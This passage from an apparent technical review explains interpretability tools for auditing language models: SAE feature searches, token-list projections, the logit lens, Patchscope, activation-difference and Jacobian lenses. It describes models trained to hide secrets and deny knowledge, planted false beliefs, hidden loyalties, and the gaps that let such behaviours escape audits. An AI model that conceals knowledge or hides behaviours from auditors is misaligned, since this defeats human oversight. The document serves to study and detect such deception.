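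Ma and colleagues then found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into web text that contained no reasoning. Their methods included putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, replacing random words with them, and inserting sequences of two or three tokens. They again used Cohen's d to measure how much the feature's activation rose, and classified the feature by the method with the largest effect.

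| Class | Effect of inserting tokens | Share of features, 14 main configurations | Share of features, 4 Gemma 2 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of 0.8 or more, p < 0.01 | 23–66% | 1–8% |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8, p < 0.01 | 6–16% | 4–18% |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5, p < 0.05 | 14–25% | 29–36% |
| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or p of 0.05 or more | 10–55% | 44–57% |

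The main configurations use Gemma 3 models and the DeepSeek model that Galichin and colleagues studied. The paper's headline result is that between 45 and 90 per cent of the features in these configurations responded to the inserted tokens, but this includes small effects. Counting only large effects, the range is 23 to 66 per cent, so three or four words can still activate many supposed reasoning features. Large effects were rare in the two older Gemma 2 models.

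Simply putting the tokens at the start of the text had the largest effect for 70 per cent of features in the one configuration where the researchers compared insertion methods. Some of the responses could be explained by the model really starting to represent second thoughts when it sees "wait", though this is harder to believe when the word comes before unrelated web text.

The researchers used a different test for the features that did not respond to inserted tokens, taking a random sample of 20 if a configuration had more than that. Gemini 3 Pro used each feature's top tokens and examples to propose what the feature might be detecting. It then wrote text without reasoning that fitted the proposed pattern, and paraphrased the feature's strongest reasoning examples. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half of its maximum strength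 on the original reasoning text. A paraphrase counted if the feature's activation fell below 5 per cent of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find at least three of each, and then gave a verdict on the feature.

Gemini evaluated 248 features this way across the 14 main configurations and another 126 from the other configurations, and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that open a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

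The striking score of zero out of 248 comes from an extremely demanding test. A feature has to stay active through every paraphrase, but SAE features have gaps even for very simple concepts, such as the first letter of a word. A persistent adversary could probably find counterexamples for many features that most researchers would accept. Another limitation is that the same model wrote the counterexamples and gave the final verdict. Ma and colleagues say that SAEs could still contain information about reasoning, either spread over many features or mixed with word cues in a single feature.

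These results are only indirect evidence about the word-list method. Ma and colleagues chose their features with a contrastive method, and although they used Galichin and colleagues' SAE in two configurations, they did not specifically test the 46 hand-picked features. The entropy penalty was meant to remove features that respond to single words. But a word list selects features because they are active near certain words, so many of them would probably respond when those words are inserted into other text. The score does not measure whether a feature stays active when the model expresses the same doubt in different words.

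An auditor can run the insertion test with little computing time. Ma and colleagues took about an hour per configuration on one A100 graphics processor to select the features and insert tokens, and another two hours to search for counterexamples. A rougher check is to measure the share of a feature's activation that falls on its 30 strongest tokens. In the main configurations, this share was over half for 30 to 78 per cent of the selected features.

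### Why sparsity favours a stable cue

Ma and colleagues also suggest why an SAE might learn the cue but not the reasoning. In their simplified model, an activation from reasoning text combines a cue, such as the word "wait", with the content of the reasoning. The cue always points in the same direction, while the content differs from case to case and is spread over many directions.

Assume that the SAE has a perfect dictionary, with one feature for each of these directions, all at right angles to one another. Assume also that it pays a penalty of λ per unit of feature strength. If the activation has size x along some direction, the strength that minimises the total loss is

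z = max(x − λ/2, 0)

The penalty subtracts λ/2 from the component in every direction and removes any component smaller than that. Suppose the cue and the content each have an overall size of 1, the cue lies in a single direction, the content is spread over 100 directions, and λ is 0.4. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The content has a typical size of only 0.1 in each direction, so nearly all of it is below 0.2 and is removed. Measured by squared length, the SAE retains 64 per cent of the cue and about 1 per cent of the content.

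Roughly the same thing happens in SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. The cue is large enough to be kept, while representing the content would take many features at once.

The calculation assumes that the content of reasoning has no stable direction, which is close to what it is meant to explain. If models have a consistent internal signal for "I should check this", an SAE could keep it as easily as it keeps "wait". Ma and colleagues present the calculation as motivation for their experiments, which are the stronger part of the case. Still, the argument gives auditors a reason to worry about complicated behaviours in general. Deception can take many forms, and if it often comes with a stock phrase, a sparse dictionary may well have an entry only for the phrase.

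### General features that stay silent

A search can also miss a feature because the feature is inactive on text where it should be active. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that seems to detect words starting with "s". It is active on most such words but not on "short", where a different feature, for the word "short" in its various forms, is active instead.

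This is called feature absorption, and it results from the sparsity penalty. The word "short" always starts with "s", so the SAE could represent it with two active features, one for "short" and one for "starts with s". If the SAE instead adds the "starts with s" direction to the "short" feature and keeps the general feature off, the reconstruction is just as good and the sparsity penalty is lower, because only one feature is active.

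Chanin and colleagues confirmed that this happens in Gemma. The "short" feature points about a fifth as much in the "starts with s" direction as the general feature does, but it activates about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature badly damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but ablating only what remained after removing its "starts with s" component had no significant effect.

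They also reproduced absorption in a toy setting with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When they changed the data so that one feature occurred only together with another, more general one, the SAE learned a version of the general feature that switched off whenever the specific one was on.

The researchers found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in sparser ones, so enlarging the dictionary doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. The measured rates are probably too low, because the researchers counted a case only when the general feature did not activate at all and a single other feature clearly took over its role.

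Gaps in what a feature detects are hard to notice from its examples. *SAEBench* (2025) illustrates this with a "starts with s" feature that is active on 95 per cent of words that start with s and misses an arbitrary 5 per cent. The feature would look reliable to anyone who read a page of its strongest examples, because the missed words would not appear there.

First letters are convenient for testing absorption because the correct answer is always known, but absorption can affect any concept that includes a narrower one. In an example from *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), an SAE may learn one feature for India and another for Asia except India. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of related concepts, which are closer to what an auditor would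 search for.

How much this matters depends on how the auditor uses the results. Suppose a model has a general feature for misleading people and a specific one for hiding losses from investors. If the auditor searches with a passage about hidden losses, the general feature may be missing from the results, but the specific one should appear and may be even more informative. The risk is greater if the auditor finds the general feature using some other text and then scans thousands of transcripts for it, because the scan could miss the hidden losses. The gaps also weaken contrasts between sets of text, because each gap lowers the general feature's average on the set where it should be active.

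Two partial remedies are to use several features together and to train the SAE differently. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activation several times, using larger and larger portions of its dictionary. The first entries have to work without the later ones, so they can't rely on more specific features to cover cases they miss. Lin tested a feature from one of these SAEs on 427 English Scrabble words that start with "z", and it was active on all of them. He adds that this doesn't mean the problem is solved, and the same SAE still had a mean score of 0.05 on SAEBench's absorption test.

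### Spelling, word pieces and other languages

Capitalization can also change which features a search returns. In another Gemma SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". This is feature splitting, which is less harmful than absorption because both features are easy to find. Still, an auditor who searches with a lower-case sentence may see only one of them. But the "short" feature covers both "short" and "SHORT", so there is no general rule about which variants share a feature.

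Tokens also complicate the search because they often don't match whole words. The lower-case "l" feature is active on "la" in the middle of the Croatian word "naplaćuje" and on the HTML tag for a list item. Models also commonly use different tokens for the same word with and without a space before it, and they split rare words into several pieces. Since a model processes text from left to right, a feature for a whole word may not become active until the last piece, or even the token after it. If the auditor ranks features only on the first piece, the search can miss that feature. Galichin and colleagues' window of a few tokens around each listed word helps catch such features.

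The safest approach is to run several versions of the same passage, including translations and versions with different capitalisation and wording, and see which features persist. Some features seem to cover a concept in many languages, such as one in Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B labelled "Falling or being in love across multiple languages". Others are specific to one language, such as the feature for Hebrew text that Bricken and colleagues found.

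Word lists are especially likely to undervalue features that work across languages. A feature for doubt that worked in both English and Chinese would be more likely to be a real reasoning feature than one that worked only in English. But if the word list were in English and the text in both languages, ReasonScore would lower the feature's score for activating on the Chinese text.

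## Searching by the words a unit makes more likely

An auditor can search for features by the text that activates them only if they have such a text, and for a hidden behaviour they may not. Searching by the words a feature makes more likely avoids this problem because it uses only the model's weights.

### Scoring tokens with one multiplication

Let d be a unit's output direction (a neuron's output weights, or an SAE feature's column of the decoder matrix), and let u_t be the vector for token t in the unembedding matrix. The unit's score for the token is the dot product

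score(t) = d · u_t

which is roughly how much the unit directly adds to the token's score when it is active at strength 1.

Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers per position, and a unit had the output direction d = (1, 0, 2). Take three tokens with the vectors " an" = (1, 0, 1), " a" = (1, 1, 0) and " the" = (0, 1, −1). (The space is part of each token.) The scores are

- " an": 1×1 + 0×0 + 2×1 = 3
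- " a": 1×1 + 0×1 + 2×0 = 1
- " the": 1×0 + 0×1 + 2×(−1) = −2

so the unit promotes " an" and suppresses " the". With a real vocabulary, the auditor sorts tens of thousands of scores and reads the top few dozen, and perhaps the bottom few dozen as well.

The unit's activation multiplies all the scores by the same number, so their order stays the same. The effect on the odds grows exponentially with the activation, because a token's probability depends on the exponential of its score. At strength 1, the unit multiplies the odds of " an" over " a" by e², or about 7. At strength 2, it multiplies them by e⁴, or about 55. A feature with an alarming list of tokens may therefore have very little direct effect if it only activates weakly.

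The auditor can also start from a token and rank all the units by their scores for it. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, each with 768 output weights, so this takes about 28 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second. But the ranking favours units with large output weights, whether or not they ever activate strongly. Dividing each score by the length of d corrects for the size of the weights, but not for how strongly the unit activates.

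Some tokens also appear on almost every list. *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* describes a tool that ranks tokens by the angle between their embeddings and a feature's direction. Tokens nearest to the average embedding were close to every feature, so lists for unrelated features looked similar. To correct for this, the tool divides each token's distance from the feature by its distance from the average embedding and lists the smallest results first. A token at a distance of 0.60 from the feature and 0.30 from the average gets 2.0, while one at 0.65 and 0.80 gets about 0.8 and moves ahead of it. This correction worked best for features that respond to a particular word or string of letters.

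### Feed-forward layers as memories

The idea of reading a unit's output weights as a list of words comes from research on feed-forward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that each neuron works like a memory entry, with its input weights as the key and its output weights as a value that favours the tokens likely to come next.

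They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they found the passage that activated it most and checked whether the next word in that passage was also the neuron's top-scoring token. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11, the match rate rose to as much as 3.5 per cent, compared with 0.0004 per cent for a random guess, but the two still differed for the vast majority of neurons.

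For a few neurons, the top token closely matched the next word in the passages that activated them most. One neuron in layer 15 has "part" as its top token, and "part" was the next word in 92 per cent of its 50 most activating passages, including one that ended "owing in large". But a layer's output combines many neurons, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the output's top token was not the top token of any single neuron in the layer.

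In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) asked graduate students to find themes among the 30 top tokens for each of a sample of neurons. One GPT-2 neuron promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". In GPT-2, 37 per cent of the tokens belonged to a theme the students could identify, compared with 16 per cent for random vectors, so people will find themes in some meaningless lists. An auditor who reads hundreds of lists looking for something sinister will probably see it in a few of them by chance.

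They then used the lists to control GPT-2. They searched for neurons that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", chose ten by hand in less than five minutes, and kept them switched on while the model wrote. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent, though the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Blocking a list of banned words reduced the share only to 46.9 per cent. The researchers had therefore used the words to find neurons with a real effect on what the model wrote. When an automatic toxicity rater chose ten neurons by their tokens instead, the share fell only to 52.7 per cent, which suggests that human judgement in reading the lists mattered a good deal.

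Geva and colleagues also found that these layers mostly work by promoting tokens. When a token lost its place as the model's top candidate, it was usually because other tokens had overtaken it, not because the most influential neurons had pushed it down. The exception was the last few layers, where neurons strongly suppressed the leading token. An auditor looking for units that stop a model from saying something, such as an admission, will probably find the bottom of the list most informative in those layers.

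### The " an" neuron

In 2023 a hackathon team found a particularly clear example of a neuron that promotes one word. The team wanted to know how GPT-2 Large chooses between " a" and " an", which depends on a word the model has not yet written. On a prompt about climbing an apple tree and picking something, the model gave " an" a 64 per cent probability. When the team changed "apple" to "lemon", " a" became more likely than " an".

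To find the parts responsible, the team ran the lemon prompt again and replaced one part's activations at a time with those from the apple prompt. Replacing the output of the whole feed-forward block in layer 31 restored 49 per cent of the difference between the scores for " an" and " a". Replacing only neuron 892 in that block restored 50 per cent.

This happened because the neuron was more or less adding the vector for " an" to the residual stream. The dot product of its output weights with that vector was far larger than with the vectors for ordinary tokens such as " any" and " had", and no other neuron in the model scored as high for " an".

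One pair of prompts is weak evidence, so the team also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The model's top prediction was " an" more often when the neuron was more active, and always at the highest activations.

The team then searched the weights for similar neurons. They first took the neuron with the highest score for " though", but its activation was a poor guide to when the model predicted that word. The neuron also promotes " however", which the test had counted as a failure. So the team looked for pairs in which the neuron's score for the token was much higher than both other neurons' scores for that token and the same neuron's scores for other tokens. The five best pairs by this measure all showed a strong relationship between the neuron's activation and the model's prediction.

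This result is encouraging for reverse queries, but it covers only the five clearest cases in the model. The team did not know how far the scores could be trusted for other pairs. The original neuron could also have made " an" more likely in a way not visible in its weights, for instance by activating another neuron in a later layer.

### Labels based on promoted words

If a unit's output weights show what it does, they should also help with labelling. EleutherAI had already suggested using promoted tokens to sharpen labels in 2024. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested how much they help, using features and neurons from four models. GPT-4o mini wrote labels from three kinds of evidence:

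- passages that activate the feature, as in the usual pipelines
- the 50 highest- and 50 lowest-scoring tokens when the feature's direction is multiplied by the unembedding matrix
- the 20 tokens whose scores change most when the researchers amplify the feature on 32 short random prompts.

Each label was then tested in two ways. In the input test, another language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label, and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. In the output test, the audited model wrote text with the feature amplified, and with each of two random features amplified. A judge model had to pick the text that matched the label, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

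For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, labels based on activating passages passed the output test 49.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for labels based on projected tokens and 54.9 per cent for those based on amplification. The order was reversed on the input test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, labels based on activating passages passed that test 85.6 per cent of the time and those based on projected tokens 71.2 per cent. Labels that combined the methods did best overall, and for Gemma they beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points on both tests.

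So the usual labels often fail to describe what a feature does to the output, and none of the labels describe it especially well. Even the best combinations scored only about 66 per cent on the output test for residual-stream features and less than 50 per cent for feed-forward features. The judge also only had to tell the feature apart from random ones, which are likely to be about something else. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe this test as fairly noisy.

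The text that activates a feature and the tokens it promotes can reveal different parts of the same behaviour. For example, one feature is active mainly on text about business and competition and promotes words to do with war, which together suggest expressions like "trade war" and "bidding war". A label search for "war" could miss this feature if its label came from activating text, and a search for units that promote " war" would not show when it is active. The researchers compared the two descriptions for 100 features where both descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 features and covered complementary aspects for 23. For another 23, the promoted tokens suggested a broader concept than the activating text did, and for the remaining 13 there was no clear relation.

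Promoted words can also help an auditor find inputs that activate features with no known activating text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as never active, and built prompts from the tokens and labels their methods produced. These prompts activated 62 per cent of the residual-stream features and 9 per cent of the feed-forward ones. Most needed only the special token that marks the beginning of a text, followed by one other token. Such prompts don't much resemble ordinary text, so it is unclear how many of these features matter in normal use.

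### Descriptions from weights alone

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced WeightLens, which describes features without a labelling model or a collection of text. It works on transcoders, which are related to SAEs but imitate a feed-forward block, and it has three steps.

First, WeightLens multiplies the feature's encoder direction by the input embeddings to find tokens that might activate the feature. It also multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix to find tokens that the feature promotes. It keeps only outliers, which for GPT-2 means tokens that score at least 4 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores were normally distributed, one or two of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would score that high by chance.

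Second, the method looks for features in earlier layers whose output directions align unusually well with this feature's encoder. Those features should help activate this one, so the method adds their tokens to the candidates. Third, it runs each candidate input token through the model and discards those that don't activate the feature. It doesn't check the promoted tokens this way, and the researchers treat them as an optional part of the description.

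On about 250 features per layer of Gemma 2 2B, the descriptions matched or beat those from activating text on two measures: whether a language model could use the description to write text that activates the feature, and whether that text activated it more than random text did. They did worse on a third measure, whether the feature is inactive on everything else. This is predictable because the last step confirms that a token activates the feature but doesn't check what else might.

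WeightLens produced a confirmed description for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. These features respond to particular tokens whatever the context. The rest depend on context, and a companion method called CircuitLens is meant to describe them by tracing circuits. Descriptions based on activating text were also poor for the features that WeightLens could not describe, so its failures seem to reflect the features as much as the method. An auditor is likely to care most about the context-dependent features, because a secret loyalty may appear only in certain conversations.

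### Early layers and words the model has just read

Projecting a direction onto the vocabulary assumes that the direction keeps its meaning through to the end of the model. That is reasonable in the last few layers but not in the first few, which may be why Geva, Schuster and colleagues found almost no agreement in the early layers. Projecting intermediate activations has the same problem. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) attributes it to representational drift, meaning that models may represent the same thing differently in different layers.

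Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured how the problem varies with depth. They counted a feature's list as coherent if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the first layers had coherent lists, while over half did in the last layer. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter did on average, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle. The percentages depend on their chosen cut-offs, but varying the cut-offs barely changed the pattern across layers.

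They also tested whether features with coherent lists affect the model's output. They removed each one on the prompt that activated it most and measured the change in the score of its top token. They compared this with the effect of removing another feature of similar size that was active at the same position but had no coherent list. The feature with the coherent list had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for features with coherent lists and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the comparison features.

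The high share in Gemma's early layers doesn't necessarily mean that those features predict words. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. Near the start of the model, the residual stream still consists largely of the vector for the token just read, so a feature that records "this word is freezer" will tend to have "freezer" at the top of its list, even if the model isn't about to output it. Llama uses two different matrices, and its early features pass a similar test when Liu and Deng compare their encoder directions with the input embeddings. Those features detect words and don't seem to predict them.

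*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examines features that are active on just one token. Their output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.67 to that token's embedding, compared with 0.39 for features that respond to several unrelated things. The similarity was weaker in later layers. So if a reverse query for " bribe" returns a feature from an early layer, that feature may only detect the word in the user's message.

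### Units that act through other units

A unit can also affect the output by changing what later parts of the model do, and the projection leaves this out. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, write the full effect of a small increase in a unit's activation as

change in scores = Uᵀ (I + J_n) … (I + J_1) d

where the columns of U are the token vectors, I is the identity matrix, and J_k describes how the k-th later block changes its output when its input changes slightly. If every J is zero, the later blocks ignore the unit and the formula reduces to Uᵀd, the ordinary projection.

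Suppose the three-number example has one later block, which responds to the unit by adding (0, 3, 0) to the residual stream. The total change is then (1, 3, 2) instead of (1, 0, 2). The score for " an" is still 3, but the score for " a" rises from 1 to 4 and the score for " the" from −2 to 1. The unit therefore mainly promotes " a" in practice, although its weights alone would indicate " an".

Lee and colleagues report that including these indirect effects gave coherent tokens for features whose ordinary projections made no sense. But each J depends on the text the model is reading, so the auditor has to choose a text after all. It is also unclear how much the correction helps with a typical feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' amplification method captures indirect effects because it runs the whole model, yet its labels did no better on Gemma's residual-stream features than labels from the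 simple projection.

Some units may hardly promote words at all. Liu and Deng used the weights to identify features that should strongly affect where the next layer's attention goes. Removing features that direct a position's attention to earlier text changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much, in the median pair, as removing comparable features. In a model with a secret loyalty, a feature like this might make later tokens attend to the user's nationality. It could be essential to the behaviour and still have a meaningless token list.

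Normalisation is a smaller complication. Before applying the unembedding matrix, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The rescaling makes a unit's effect smaller when the rest of the stream is large, but it affects all tokens alike. The learned weights can change the order of the tokens, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues and Liu and Deng both apply the final normalisation to the unit's direction before projecting it. This is an approximation, because the model normalises the whole stream, not a single direction. Applying the normalisation may not matter much for the lists, since Geva, Caciularu and colleagues reached the same conclusions with and without it.

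### Concepts that have no token

Every result of this search is a token from the vocabulary, and many concepts have no token of their own. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of features that track a token's position in the text. Longer or rarer words are a more common problem. An auditor looking for hidden opposition to AI regulation might search for "overreach", but if the model splits that word in two, the best available query is something like " over", which many unrelated units will promote.

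*VASAE* (2026) proposes training an SAE so that its directions lie close to token embeddings, which gives each feature a token as its name. This should make the dictionary easier to search by token. The method can't name a concept that the vocabulary lacks, and a feature for such a concept may be mislabeled with the nearest word.

Even when a suitable token exists, a unit's top tokens may not show what the model would say about the subject. One Gemma feature in Liu and Deng's sample has "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust" among its top tokens. From these tokens, an auditor could not tell whether the feature makes the model more or less trusting. Flattery is even harder to search for because it uses the same words as deserved praise. A search for units that promote " brilliant" would also return the ones a model uses to praise good work.

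## Translating activations into words

A token list made from weights is the same for every input. To find out what a model represents at a particular point in an input, such as just before it declines to answer a question, an auditor can translate its activations at that point into words. The translation covers the whole residual stream at one position, rather than a single unit.

### Three ways to read an activation

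For the logit lens, the auditor runs the model on a text, takes the residual-stream vector h at one layer and position, and applies the model's own final steps to it:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here norm is the final normalisation, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The auditor then reads a list of the most probable tokens. A 40-token text in a 32-layer model gives 1,280 of these lists, so it makes sense to choose one layer and a few positions.

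In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to models they had trained to keep secrets. One model assumes its user is a woman when answering questions, but denies knowing the user's gender. During one such denial, its activations at a middle layer translated into words that strongly indicated a female user. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, so it shows only that translation can work.

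The logit lens mainly shows what the model might say next. In a denial, the next words are likely to be ones such as "information" or "cannot", which can keep the secret off the list. Cywiński and colleagues therefore also measured the cosine similarity between the activation and each token's input embedding. They suggest that this may bring up words for concepts active at the current position rather than predictions for the next one.

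How much the two methods differ depends on the model. Gemma 2, the model used for the gender secret, has the same matrix for input embeddings and output logits, so the two rankings can differ only because of the final normalisation's learned weights and the lengths of the token vectors. Suppose h = (3, 1), and two tokens have the vectors (2, 2) and (1.5, 0.5). The dot products are 8 and 5, so the logit lens (leaving out the normalisation weights) ranks the token with the longer vector first. The cosine similarities are 0.89 and 1, so ranking by cosine reverses the order. In a model with separate matrices, such as Llama 3.1 8B, the lists can have much less in common.

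Patchscope, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the model itself to translate an activation into words. The auditor writes a second prompt that repeats each word, such as "king → king, seven → seven, ?", and runs the model on it. At the question mark, the auditor inserts the activation from the first text, multiplied by a number λ. If the model continues the pattern, its next token should be a word for what the activation represents.

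This can succeed where the other two methods fail because the remaining layers process the activation before the model outputs a token, so the activation doesn't already need to resemble a token vector. But those layers may also add information, so a word from Patchscope could be one the model inferred from the activation rather than one the activation contained. The result also depends on λ, whereas the length of h has practically no effect on the other two rankings.

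### Subtracting the original model

Much of any activation has to do with the text the model is reading, which is rarely what the auditor wants to know about. An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can remove most of this by subtraction. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their version of this the Activation Difference Lens. They ran a fine-tuned model (one that has had further training on a particular dataset) and its original on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text, and calculated

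δ_j = mean over texts of (h_j of the fine-tuned model − h_j of the original)

at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five token positions j. Whatever the two models represent in the same way cancels out. The text has nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and after so few tokens there is hardly any context, so what remains is a constant difference between the models.

The researchers translated each δ_j with the logit lens and with Patchscope, using a language model to choose λ. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ_j at every position while it answered 20 everyday prompts. They used the largest multiple that kept the answers coherent.

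They tested this on 33 planted-behaviour models, built from seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

- twenty trained on synthetic documents to believe false facts, such as false advice about baking cakes
- six trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, which made them misaligned more generally
- six trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it
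- one trained on sequences of numbers that gave it a preference for cats.

For the cat model, the Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", along with an arrow and line breaks that presumably come from the prompt's format. When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about "cozy cat coffee". For one of the cake models, the list had "Culinary" near the top and included the Korean words for "art" and "science". An auditor who reads only English would have to look those up.

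On average, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of behaviour and the underlying model. GPT-5 mini judged relevance using a description of the training aim, and the figures are for the best-scoring of the five positions. An auditor would see all five lists without knowing which to trust. The logit lens gave weaker results than Patchscope.

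Minder and colleagues then gave the material to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. The agent received the translated tokens, along with one steered and one ordinary answer to each of the 20 prompts. Some versions could also chat with the fine-tuned model and the original model. For comparison, other agents had only the ordinary answers and the chats. Each agent made five attempts, and a grader that was given the correct answer scored each description from 1 to 5.

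| Agent's evidence | Chat interactions | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated tokens and steered answers | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Translated tokens and steered answers | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| No internals | 50 | 39% | 1% |

(One model out of 33 would be 3 per cent, so the figure of 1 per cent presumably counts individual attempts.)

A grade of 2 means the agent identified the broad aim, which for a false-fact model is just the topic. An agent could earn it by reporting that a model's training was about baking cakes, without finding the instruction to bake at 450 degrees. The agent also had the steered answers, which closely resembled the fine-tuning data, so the 91 per cent score does not measure the translated tokens alone. Still, the agent with no chats did far better than the one with fifty, which is strong evidence that the activation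 differences contained something that ordinary questioning missed. The main exception was the secret-word models, which openly described their game in chats.

### Why these traces are so easy to read

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by representing cakes all the time, whatever it is reading. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along the direction δ with the original model's:

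h_new = P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

The matrix P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ. Replacing that part made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. On ordinary text, it made the Qwen and Llama models better, as one would expect if the trace hurt predictions outside the cake documents. The Gemma model got slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing unrelated directions in that model had a similar effect.

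If this explanation is correct, more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents weakened it substantially. With equal numbers of each, no agent reached an average grade above 2. But the models also absorbed the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, where the trace had disappeared with just the 4,000 extra texts.

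More ordinary kinds of training left weaker traces. Chat tuning, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, left little or no trace that the method could read. Adapting a model to a specialist domain left traces that the method could partly detect.

So the 91 per cent applies to models fine-tuned entirely on one topic. Companies train chat models on a wide range of topics, and a hidden behaviour might come from a small part of that training. The result is more relevant to somebody who downloads an open model, trains it on one narrow dataset and publishes it, because Minder and colleagues made their models in much the same way. The auditor may not need the exact predecessor of such a model. The agent did about as well on the ten models the researchers tried when they subtracted the activations of the base model, which had no chat tuning.

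Small training datasets can make white-box tools look unrealistically good when researchers test translation methods on models with planted behaviours. Cywiński and colleagues worried about this because they had only 300 conversations for each secret word and 500 examples for the gender secret. Citing Minder and colleagues' result, they added ten times as much unrelated chat data.

### The Jacobian lens

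Because of representational drift, the logit lens often gives nonsense in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues' formula takes account of what later layers do, but only on one text at a time. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average this kind of correction over many texts, which gives one fixed matrix for each layer ℓ:

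J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The term on the right is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final residual stream at position t′ changes when each number at layer ℓ and position t changes slightly. The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and a thousand texts. The readout is then

p = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

which is the logit lens with one extra multiplication. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the two are the same.

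Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and the vectors for " yes" and " no" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the later layers on average swap the two numbers, an activation of (1, 0) will tend to make the model say " no". The logit lens would translate this activation as " yes", and the Jacobian lens would translate it as " no". Because the Jacobian lens's average includes later positions, it also picks up words that the activation makes the model more likely to say later, even if not next.

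Computing the matrices takes one backward pass (the step that computes these sensitivities) per text for every number in the residual stream. For a model with 4,096 numbers per position, a thousand texts would require about four million passes, though these can be batched. Matrices computed from ten texts were enough to do better than the logit lens. Once the matrices are computed, each reading takes a single matrix multiplication per layer, and no auxiliary network needs training. The code is public, and Neuronpedia hosts readings for open models, but the main experiments used Anthropic's Claude models, whose weights outsiders don't have.

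Gurnee and colleagues compared the methods on prompts that require an intermediate idea found in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one prompt, the intermediate idea is Mars and the answer is "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers progressed. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but gave fragments such as "vah" in the first 58 per cent of the model. The tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer to match the model's final prediction, showed "red" from 38 per cent of the way through and mostly skipped the intermediate steps.

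The Jacobian lens found more of the intermediate ideas than the other two methods on all six kinds of prompt tested, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which is probably an advantage for an auditor, since anybody can already read the model's output. None of the methods gave anything readable in roughly the first third of the layers.

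### Changing a word to change the answer

A word in a readout could be a by-product that the model never uses. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping one word for another in the model's activations. A token's direction at layer ℓ is its row of W_U J_ℓ. To swap "spider" for "ant", they measured how strongly the activation pointed in each word's direction, exchanged the two values, and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

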